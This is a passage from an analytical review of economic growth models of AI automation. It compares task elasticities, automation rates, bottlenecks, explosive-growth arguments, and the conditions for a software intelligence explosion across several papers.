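Comparing the pace of automation in each forecast suggests that the elasticity does not explain the spread in growth rates, even though the highest elasticity goes with the fastest growth. The pace here is the percentage of remaining human work that machines take over in a year. In the substantial scenario, for example, the share of work that AI has taken over outright rises from 5.3 to 9 percent during 2029, an increase equal to about 4 percent of the work people were still doing. Only a rough figure is possible for GATE. If AI did almost nothing at the start of 2025 and could do 30 percent of tasks two or three years later, as the default growth path suggests, it took over 11 to 16 percent of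 the remaining tasks a year.

| Forecast | Task elasticity | Remaining human work automated in a year | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest scenario, 2029 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Past business trends, at the start | 0.3 | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Computer-like progress, at the start | 0.3 | 4% | 5.2% |
| Substantial scenario, 2029 | 0.5 | 4% | 5.4% |
| Extreme scenario, 2029 | 0.5 | 14% | 15.4% |
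| GATE default, around 2027 | 0.61 | 11–16% | Above 20% |

Jones and Tonetti report growth per person, so the table adds their 1 percent population growth. Growth rises with the pace of automation in almost every row. The two forecasts with a pace of 4 percent nearly agree, even though one uses an elasticity of 0.3 and the other 0.5. Such a close match is partly luck, because the models count tasks differently and start from different baselines, but it is hard to explain by luck why faster automation goes with faster growth.

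In the model by Aghion and colleagues, when automation is the only source of long-run growth, each percentage point of automation adds 1.4 points of growth at an elasticity of 0.3, 2 points at 0.5 and 2.6 points at 0.61. The choice among these elasticities can change a forecast by a factor of about 1.8, much less than the roughly thirtyfold variation in the pace of automation in the table.

The elasticity still matters because it sets the ceiling if automation stalls, and over many decades it strengthens or weakens the loop between ideas and automation. But among modelers who agree that tasks are complements, most of the disagreement about the next few decades is over how quickly machines will take over work. One of the three models bases that pace on past experience, another on a calculation of what investors ought to do, and the third on a set of assumptions.

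### Is the past pace a good guide?

Critics of Jones and Tonetti have concentrated on the pace, even when they say they are disputing weak links. The model leaves out the incentive to work on bottlenecks, which Coey raised as an objection, because a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task in fixed proportions. That incentive is strong by Jones and Tonetti's own numbers. In 2023 people did 19 percent of tasks and received 58 percent of income, so the average human task cost about three times as much as the average task. If people did only 5 percent of tasks and still received 64 percent of income, as in the simulation where the human share keeps shrinking, each human task would cost nearly thirteen times the average, and the reward for automating one would be about four times as large relative to the economy as in 2023.

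However, bottlenecks have always offered inventors the largest rewards, and the automation rate over seventy years was still 1.7 percent a year. Coey's objection would raise the forecast only if AI made research on tasks that are hard to automate more productive, or if inventors responded to the growing rewards much more strongly than in the past. Both are plausible, but neither appears in the historical data.

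Coey also doubts that the parameters of the research process will stay the same as AI spreads, since AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work. Suppose that a lasting 1 percent rise in research spending raised the stock of ideas by half a percent instead of a third of a percent. In the slow run, Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.43, and growth would eventually explode. By the shortcut, though, the explosion would take more than a century at a starting growth rate of 2 percent. Better research would do little for near-term growth unless it also made machines improve much faster at the tasks people now do. Coey separately objects that a single stock of ideas leaves no room for AI that improves AI, which might produce that faster improvement.

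His proposal to add digital workers, whose stock grows through its own investment, changes the model less than it seems to. Machines and people are already perfect substitutes within a task, so a digital worker is a machine that is good at many tasks. Adding them makes a difference only if their number grows faster than capital in general, or if they can do tasks that other machines can't. GATE is close to the model with digital workers added, and its investment figures show how easily such a model can predict more investment than actually occurs.

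Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest case Jones presents. The post's main argument is that AI broke the long trend about a decade ago, when systems began to learn in ways that carry over from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this. The post cites as evidence for the break a graph by the evaluation group METR, in which the length of tasks AI can complete keeps growing.

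The point about the data is right, and it is the best reason to distrust the slow run. The METR graph is weaker evidence for a particular speed of automation, because it tracks what AI can do, not how much work firms have handed over to it. In the extreme scenario for 2030, AI can do half of human work but does or helps with only 30 percent. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after the 2005 driverless-vehicle race run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. But driving is only one task, and a physical one, so it may not tell us much about how quickly offices will adopt AI.

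Bayesian Investor also attributes the slow growth in Jones's model almost entirely to the elasticity and hardly at all to the automation rate. The two runs in the March paper contradict this. Both use an elasticity of 0.3, but after twenty years growth is below 2.5 percent in one and close to 10 percent in the other. The post's argument about when robots will match people is stronger, since it concerns the pace of automation.

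The pace of automation needed for rapid growth still depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If people still do some essential work in 2040 and automation supplies all the growth, growing 30 percent a year requires firms to automate about 24 percent of the remaining human tasks each year at an elasticity of 0.2, and 15 percent at 0.5. Jones and Tonetti estimate that firms have automated 1.7 percent a year since 1950.

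## Whether full automation removes the limit, in production and in research

Those required rates of automation are based on the assumption that people will still be doing some essential work in 2040, which forecasters who expect explosive growth can reject. A task holds back the others only while it is scarce, and the tasks left to people are scarce because people, unlike machines, can't be manufactured. If machines could do every task, an economy could expand all of them together. Doubling the amount of every task doubles output whether the task elasticity is 0.1 or 10, so the elasticity would no longer limit growth.

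### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu describe a fully automated economy with the formula Y = A·K^β, which doesn't include the task elasticity. K is everything people can build more of, including AI workers, and A is the productivity that comes from ideas. Doubling K multiplies output by 2^β. Doubling research eventually multiplies A by about 2^0.32, or 1.25, a figure they take from a study of how hard it has become to find new ideas. A larger economy can put more into both K and research, so growth keeps accelerating if β plus 0.32 is greater than one.

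So β only has to exceed 0.68. At that value, doubling the number of machines and AI workers would raise output by 60 percent instead of 100. The condition can therefore hold even with considerable shortages of land, energy or anything else that doesn't grow along with the machines.

They also calculate that if people keep 10 percent of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, unlimited machine output on the rest raises total output 100-fold once displaced workers move to the tasks people still do. They defend elasticities of that size with capital–labor estimates between 0.45 and 0.87, but those estimates set only an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks. At 0.3, the gain is 27-fold, which would still mean explosive growth if it arrived within twelve years.

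Complementarity between tasks also affects when the growth arrives. Suppose machines take over 1 percent of the original tasks every year and perform them in unlimited amounts, and displaced workers always move to the remaining tasks.

| Tasks already automated | Growth over the next year, elasticity 0.5 | Growth over the next year, elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 50 percent | 4.1% | 2.9% |
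| 90 percent | 23% | 16% |
| 95 percent | 56% | 38% |

Automation covers the same number of tasks each year, but the later years remove much more of what limits output. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that even slow automation would probably lead to explosive growth, as long as it eventually covers every task.

The weak point is the assumption that automation advances by a steady one percentage point a year. Going from 95 to 96 percent in one year means automating a fifth of the remaining human tasks, more than ten times the past rate of 1.7 percent. If firms instead automated a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth from automation would not speed up. The last tasks may also remain because they are the hardest to automate.

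Erdil and Besiroglu reply with estimates of the computation needed to train AI systems. On the most pessimistic estimate they consider plausible, training a system that can do everything takes about ten billion times as much computation as training one that first affects the economy noticeably. They think better chips, better algorithms and more spending would close that gap in 30 to 40 years at most. Training computation is a natural measure for cognitive work but a less informative one for robots, and they name general-purpose robotics as one of the more convincing reasons for doubt. After considering nine objections, they estimate about a 50% chance of explosive growth this century, provided that AI able to do nearly all tasks arrives.

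### Bottleneck work and supplementary work

Restrepo, Acemoglu's coauthor on the task model, reaches a related conclusion in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) without choosing an elasticity. He assumes that, for every kind of work, some finite amount of computing can eventually replicate what a person does, and that total computing grows without limit. For physical work, "computing" includes the energy the machines need.

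He calls a kind of work a bottleneck if output can't grow forever unless the amount of that work, or the price people will pay for it, also grows without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, maintaining infrastructure and keeping order. All other work is supplementary, meaning an economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of it, and its price stops rising. He suggests that hospitality, crafts, customer support and perhaps academic economics are supplementary.

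This definition is broader than Jones and Tonetti's definition of a weak link, which requires an elasticity below one. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 2, a thousandfold increase in one input raised output 266-fold and the pay of the scarce input 16-fold. The scarce input did not cap output, but its pay would keep rising forever, so it is a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition.

The rising price leads firms to automate the work. Replicating an hour of a builder's time takes a fixed amount of computing, which limits its cost. If people did all the building while everything else expanded, the price of building would climb until it passed that cost, and firms would switch to machines. Supplementary work may never become that expensive, in which case people keep doing it.

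Suppose that each unit of output takes one hour of office work and one hour of building work, and that the two are perfect complements, so neither can make up for the other. A hundred people can each do one hour of either. One unit of computing replicates an hour of office work, but replicating an hour of building work takes 99 units.

| Units of computing | Output | Who does the building |
|---|---|---|
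| 0 | 50 | Half of the people |
| 100 | 100 | All of the people |
| 1,000 | 109 | People, with a little help from machines |
| 10,000 | 199 | People and machines, about equally |
| 1,000,000 | 10,099 | Machines, for all but 1 percent |

The first 100 units of computing take over the office work, all the workers move to the building sites, and output doubles to 100. Growth then almost stops, because each further unit of output takes 100 units of computing. If computing grows by 30 percent a year, output grows by only 0.3 percent in the first year after that. About 18 years later it is growing by 15 percent a year, and after another 18 years by nearly 30 percent. If machines could never do the building, output would stay at 100.

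The elasticity is zero in both cases, so whether growth hits a permanent ceiling or becomes very fast depends on whether machines can do the harder work at some finite cost. The size of that cost determines how long growth stalls.

An hour of building saves 99 units of computing, so it is worth 0.99 units of output, about twice what a person earned before. Pay stays at that level while output grows a hundredfold, so labor's share of income falls to about 1 percent. Restrepo shows that total wages never fall below their pre-AI level, provided computing and labor are the only scarce inputs.

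In Restrepo's model, output grows at the same rate as computing in the long run, even if people keep the supplementary jobs. By his figures, the world's computing capacity rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or 29 percent a year. An economy growing that fast would be on the edge of explosive growth. But in those years the computer industry could draw power, buildings and workers from a much larger economy. Restrepo takes the growth of computing as given, so his model doesn't show whether the supply of chips, robots and power plants could grow that quickly once all production depended on them.

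The same assumption explains why his model has no runaway growth even when machines also do the research. New ideas then make output grow faster than computing, but only by a constant factor. With the value of 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu use, output would grow 1.32 times as fast as computing. In their model, output also pays for more AI workers, so when output grows faster, the number of AI workers does too.

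### Automation that outruns the Baumol effect

Restrepo assumes that machines will be able to do every kind of work. *Data-Driven Automation* derives nearly the same result from the way machines learn. In its model, a task generates data whenever a person or a machine does it. A machine's productivity at the task is proportional to the accumulated data raised to a power η between zero and one. If η is 0.2, doubling the data makes machines 15 percent more productive.

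Machines eventually take over all tasks if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is at most 1/η. Since η is below one, 1/η is above one, so every economy with complementary tasks (σ < 1) meets the condition. If η is 0.2, the condition holds for any σ up to 5.

Suppose that automation stopped while people still did some tasks. Machines would keep improving at their own tasks, and because the tasks are complements, the Baumol effect would shift spending toward human work. Wages would rise without limit relative to the cost of machines. Data from the tasks people did would also keep improving the machines that could do them. Eventually a machine would do one of those tasks more cheaply than a person, and automation would start again.

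If the elasticity is above 1/η, and tasks differ enough in how well machines learn from their data, the result reverses. Buyers shift toward the tasks machines already do well, most of the new data comes from those tasks, and people keep doing the rest. Complementarity slows growth while the set of automated tasks is fixed, but when machines learn from data, it also directs machines and data to the lagging tasks.

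Nothing in the model implies that full automation will come soon. If the number of machines is fixed, the share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks in proportion to time raised to the power −η/(1−η). With η at 0.2, each halving takes 15 times as long as all the time before it. If people still did 20 percent of tasks after ten years, they would do 10 percent after 160 years. If people can build more machines, this result no longer holds and growth becomes explosive.

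The model also assumes that enough data can make machines arbitrarily productive at any task. The paper motivates this by noting that AI systems make fewer errors as they train on more data, but acknowledges that inferring economic productivity from lower error rates is a substantial assumption.

### Work that machines can't do or that people won't hand over

All three arguments hold only if machines can do every essential task at some finite cost. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, questions that premise for physical work.

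In his main case, machines can never do some essential physical task. Cognitive and physical work have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of one, computing grows by 22 percent a year, and the number of workers and their productivity stay the same. Output then grows about half as fast as computing, roughly 10 percent a year, and labor keeps half of all income. Assuming an elasticity of one favors growth, because output would approach a ceiling if the elasticity were below one.

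The conclusion is very different if machines can do physical work but need far more computing for it. In Bara's numerical example, physical work takes ten million times as much computing as cognitive work. Machines can take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. At the example's growth rate, each further factor of ten in the computing required adds only 11.5 years, and better software would shorten the wait. Bara describes his figures for the computing required as rough.

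The objection is therefore decisive only if machines can never do some essential task, which is hard to believe. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the human brain shows how little energy and data human-level performance needs in principle. But a delay of several decades in automating such a task is quite believable, and it would make forecasts of explosive growth by 2040 wrong.

People may also keep tasks because they don't trust machines with them. A law could require human supervision in hospitals and courtrooms, or companies could insist that people make the important decisions. While such a rule lasts, it has the same effect on output as a task that machines can't do. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this could plausibly block explosive growth if a quarter of tasks stayed with people and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were one third. By their formula, output would still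 rise eightfold, but growth would average 30 percent a year only if the gain took less than eight years.

They doubt that such rules would last, because the economic and military rewards for breaking them would be so large. They compare them to nuclear arms control, which has not kept nuclear weapons from spreading.

Human services raise a different problem because buyers may want a person even when the machine's work is excellent. Restrepo argues that enough computing can make up for the missing human touch, and he doubts that parents would keep a sick child from a far more capable AI doctor for the sake of it. His argument is convincing where people care about the result, but less so where the person is part of the product. For example, people still pay to watch human chess tournaments, although programs have long beaten the best players.

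A better answer uses Restrepo's other category, supplementary work. If chess, concerts and similar services are supplementary, their price eventually stops rising and growth continues without them. Whether they are supplementary depends on what people will want when they are much richer, which nobody has measured.

Erdil and Besiroglu think it realistic that buyers would insist on people for 5 to 10 percent of today's tasks, and that the elasticity of substitution between those tasks and the rest is 0.7. Output could then rise a thousandfold or more before reaching the limit. The task share and the elasticity are judgments rather than estimates, and the gain assumes that everyone moves into the human-only work.

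The boom is shorter under more cautious assumptions. Suppose that 1 percent of spending initially goes to services only people can provide, that the amount of those services is fixed, and that everything else grows by 50 percent a year. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output grows by more than 30 percent a year for about ten years and rises 35-fold. Growth then fades as output approaches 100 times its starting level. On these assumptions, explosive growth would still occur, but a preference for human services would eventually end it.

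### Land, energy and the weights in GDP

Even if machines can do everything, people can't easily make more land and energy, so doubling the machines and AI workers may not double output. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that growth can accelerate as long as doubling the machines and AI workers raises output by at least 60 percent, and that the physical limits are still far away. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and only about 1.5 percent of habitable land is built up.

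They conclude that output has room to grow roughly a hundredfold even if nobody learns to use land or energy more efficiently. At 30 percent growth a year, that would take less than 18 years. So land and energy probably don't rule out explosive growth, but they could keep it short unless efficiency improves quickly. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of both.

Construction speed could also limit growth. Explosive growth would require adding factories, power plants and robots about as fast as output grows. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, the closest precedent is China, which sustained growth of around 10 percent a year and reached about 15 percent at its fastest. Explosive growth would mean twice that peak rate. They expect AI to speed up construction, which is plausible, but permits, mines and power grids would remain constraints.

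The last objection is that the Baumol effect also slows measured GDP growth, because statisticians weight each product's growth by its current share of spending. In the calculation with human-only services, people have more than 50 times as many machine-made goods after ten years, but the share of spending on those goods has fallen from 99 percent to about 65 percent. Measured growth slows even though production of the goods is still rising by 50 percent a year. The forecast of physical abundance could still be correct, but it would not imply equally fast growth in GDP.

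Erdil and Besiroglu's equations imply that if preferences follow a CES function, growth measured with current spending weights exactly matches growth in an index of consumer satisfaction. In that case, the shrinking weight correctly reflects that buyers get less out of the additional goods, and is not a statistical quirk.

They also argue that chip production, energy use or military strength could grow explosively even if GDP didn't. That is a good reason to care about more than GDP, but it doesn't support a forecast of explosive growth as they define it, in terms of measured output.

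Ordinary measurement errors seem less important. Statistical agencies are slow to include new products, but Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014.

### Research as a set of complementary tasks

Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up the change but might not produce it alone. Research still matters for timing, because AI may be able to do much of it before it can do construction or nursing. Like production, research consists of many tasks that may be poor substitutes for one another.

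In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's 2021 report, calculates how much those tasks would hold research back. He considers a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. About a third of research spending goes to things other than labor. If machines became infinitely productive at all the research tasks they already do, and the task elasticity were 0.5, research would go 2.25 times as fast. The gain is finite because the laboratory can only spend the money it saves on more people for the remaining tasks. If AI improved only half of the machines' tasks in this way, because telescopes and centrifuges stayed as they are, research would go 44 percent faster.

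Taking over tasks from researchers has a much larger effect. The table assumes that machines are infinitely good at everything they do.

| Researchers' tasks that machines take over | Speed of research compared with today |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25 percent | 4 times |
| 50 percent | 9 times |
| 90 percent | 225 times |

A tenfold acceleration therefore requires machines to take over slightly more than half of the tasks that researchers now do, however productive the machines are. Beyond that point, the more tasks machines take over, the less productive they need to be. They have to become about 100 times as productive if they take over 60 percent of the tasks, but only about ten times as productive if they take over 80 percent.

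Benjamin Jones bases the elasticity on a study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covers hundreds of scientific and technical fields and implies a value of about 0.5 in the median field. That value is inferred from differences among the people on research teams. It could be quite different for AI, because how easily one scientist makes up for another may be a poor guide to how easily machine reasoning makes up for a missing laboratory test.

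He expects large differences between fields. Superhuman AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking. It might do much less for drug development or particle physics, which depend on experiments. He also expects the initial acceleration to fade in many fields, because ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

### Automation that keeps going

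Those calculations take the amount of automation and the research budget as given. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study two loops through which progress feeds back into research. Discoveries in one research sector help other sectors, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to become harder to find.

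In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, software research is fully automated and automation in other sectors is a modest 5 percent. Output in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result as long as machines take over further tasks quickly enough.

In Benjamin Jones's formula, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and abundant, very productive machines, each halving of the tasks left to researchers makes research four times as fast. If the halving stops when researchers have a tenth of their present tasks, research levels off at 225 times today's speed. If it continues, research can keep accelerating even though people always have some tasks left. The two papers are therefore compatible and differ mainly on whether automation stops.

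The six-year figure deserves caution because it starts from complete automation of software research and assumes that better software would greatly help industries in which people still do most of the research. No real economy can produce infinite output, so at most the figure indicates that growth could become extremely fast within a few years.

Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, give a reason why automating more research might not bring proportionally more progress. When AI speeds up everyone's research, rivals replace a company's invention sooner, so it earns profits for a shorter time. In their model, some automation leads firms to attempt bolder combinations of ideas, but past a certain point they can turn to safer, smaller steps. Knowledge may still grow faster because the small steps come more often, though in some simulations its growth slows.

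### Computing power and AI researchers

AI development also needs computing power for experiments. Researchers test an idea by training a model with it, and extra thinking does not provide the chips. The elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor is therefore separate from the elasticity between research tasks. The elasticity between computing power and research labor matters most for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without additional chips or human researchers.

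If the supply of chips is fixed and the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers is below one, unlimited numbers of AI researchers face the same kind of limit as any other abundant input. If computing for experiments makes up half the cost of AI research and the elasticity is 0.5, they could at most double the speed of progress. Automating the last human task would not raise this limit, because the scarce input is chips.

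Existing estimates don't settle which case applies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) for estimates ranging from perfect complements to substitutes.

The conflict probably arises because the answer depends on what counts as an experiment. Suppose that computing becomes much cheaper relative to salaries, and a laboratory doubles its staff, acquires ten times as much computing, and uses ten times as much to train its largest model. If researchers learn what they need from small models of a fixed size, each can now run five times as many experiments, and the laboratory seems to have replaced labor with computing quite easily. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the newest model, the laboratory can run no more experiments than before, and each researcher has half as many. The mix has then shifted away from experiments,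 and the same records suggest that computing and labor are strong complements.

A low elasticity would not necessarily stop an explosion, since better algorithms can also reduce the compute each experiment needs, letting researchers run more experiments on the same chips. That helps only if small or low-compute experiments remain informative about large models.

### Efficiency and capability in AI research

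*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, leaves experiments aside and examines whether AI researchers running on a fixed stock of chips could sustain an intelligence explosion. It separates progress in capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research a chip produces on those tasks. Simpler models combine the two.

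An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does its tasks ever more cheaply while people limit the rest. If only capability improves, the same number of AI researchers has to cover more tasks, so even complete automation adds nothing further once they are spread evenly. The paper expresses the two conditions as returns to research:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort

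capability returns = shrinkage of the human share ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

Growth and shrinkage are continuous yearly rates, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. Unless both returns exceed one, each round of progress makes the next one slower.

The central estimate for efficiency is barely above the threshold. The number of researchers at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, and the efficiency of AI systems at a fixed level of performance has grown about 2.5-fold, which gives returns of 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, and the process needs a twofold gain to keep going.

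The capability estimate uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time. Since 2023 that length has doubled every 131 days. The paper combines this rate with the range of task lengths in METR's tests and concludes that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that people still do. Software accounts for 46 percent of the improvement and additional computing for the rest. With an elasticity of 0.61, the value from GATE, capability returns are 3.45.

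The elasticity of substitution between research tasks hardly matters here. Even if the tasks were perfect complements, the central estimate for capability would be 1.35, still above one. When the paper varies all its inputs at once, an explosion occurs in 49 percent of 200,000 random draws. Uncertainty about the elasticity accounts for 2 percent of the variation in the outcome, compared with 45 percent for uncertainty about the pace of efficiency gains. Efficiency is weaker than capability in 80 percent of draws.

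The paper lists other estimates of efficiency returns that also fall on both sides of one, with central values from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing, and that an explosion is therefore likely once AI development is fully automated.

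The 49 percent is the share of assumed input values that lead to an explosion, and the paper warns against reading it as a probability. The four estimates of efficiency growth that the paper combines range from 0.09 to 1.17 on its yearly scale. The capability estimate is less certain than its distance from the threshold suggests, because it is based on 96 test tasks. It also depends on the assumption that if AI can do a task of a given length, it can do every shorter research task. But choosing which question to study may take an expert ten minutes and still be harder to automate than a week of programming.

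Leaving out experiments probably makes an explosion look more likely than it is, because a shortage of chips for training runs could slow progress even if both conditions held. But the paper also leaves out full automation of research and AI with better research judgment than any person, either of which could make an explosion more likely.
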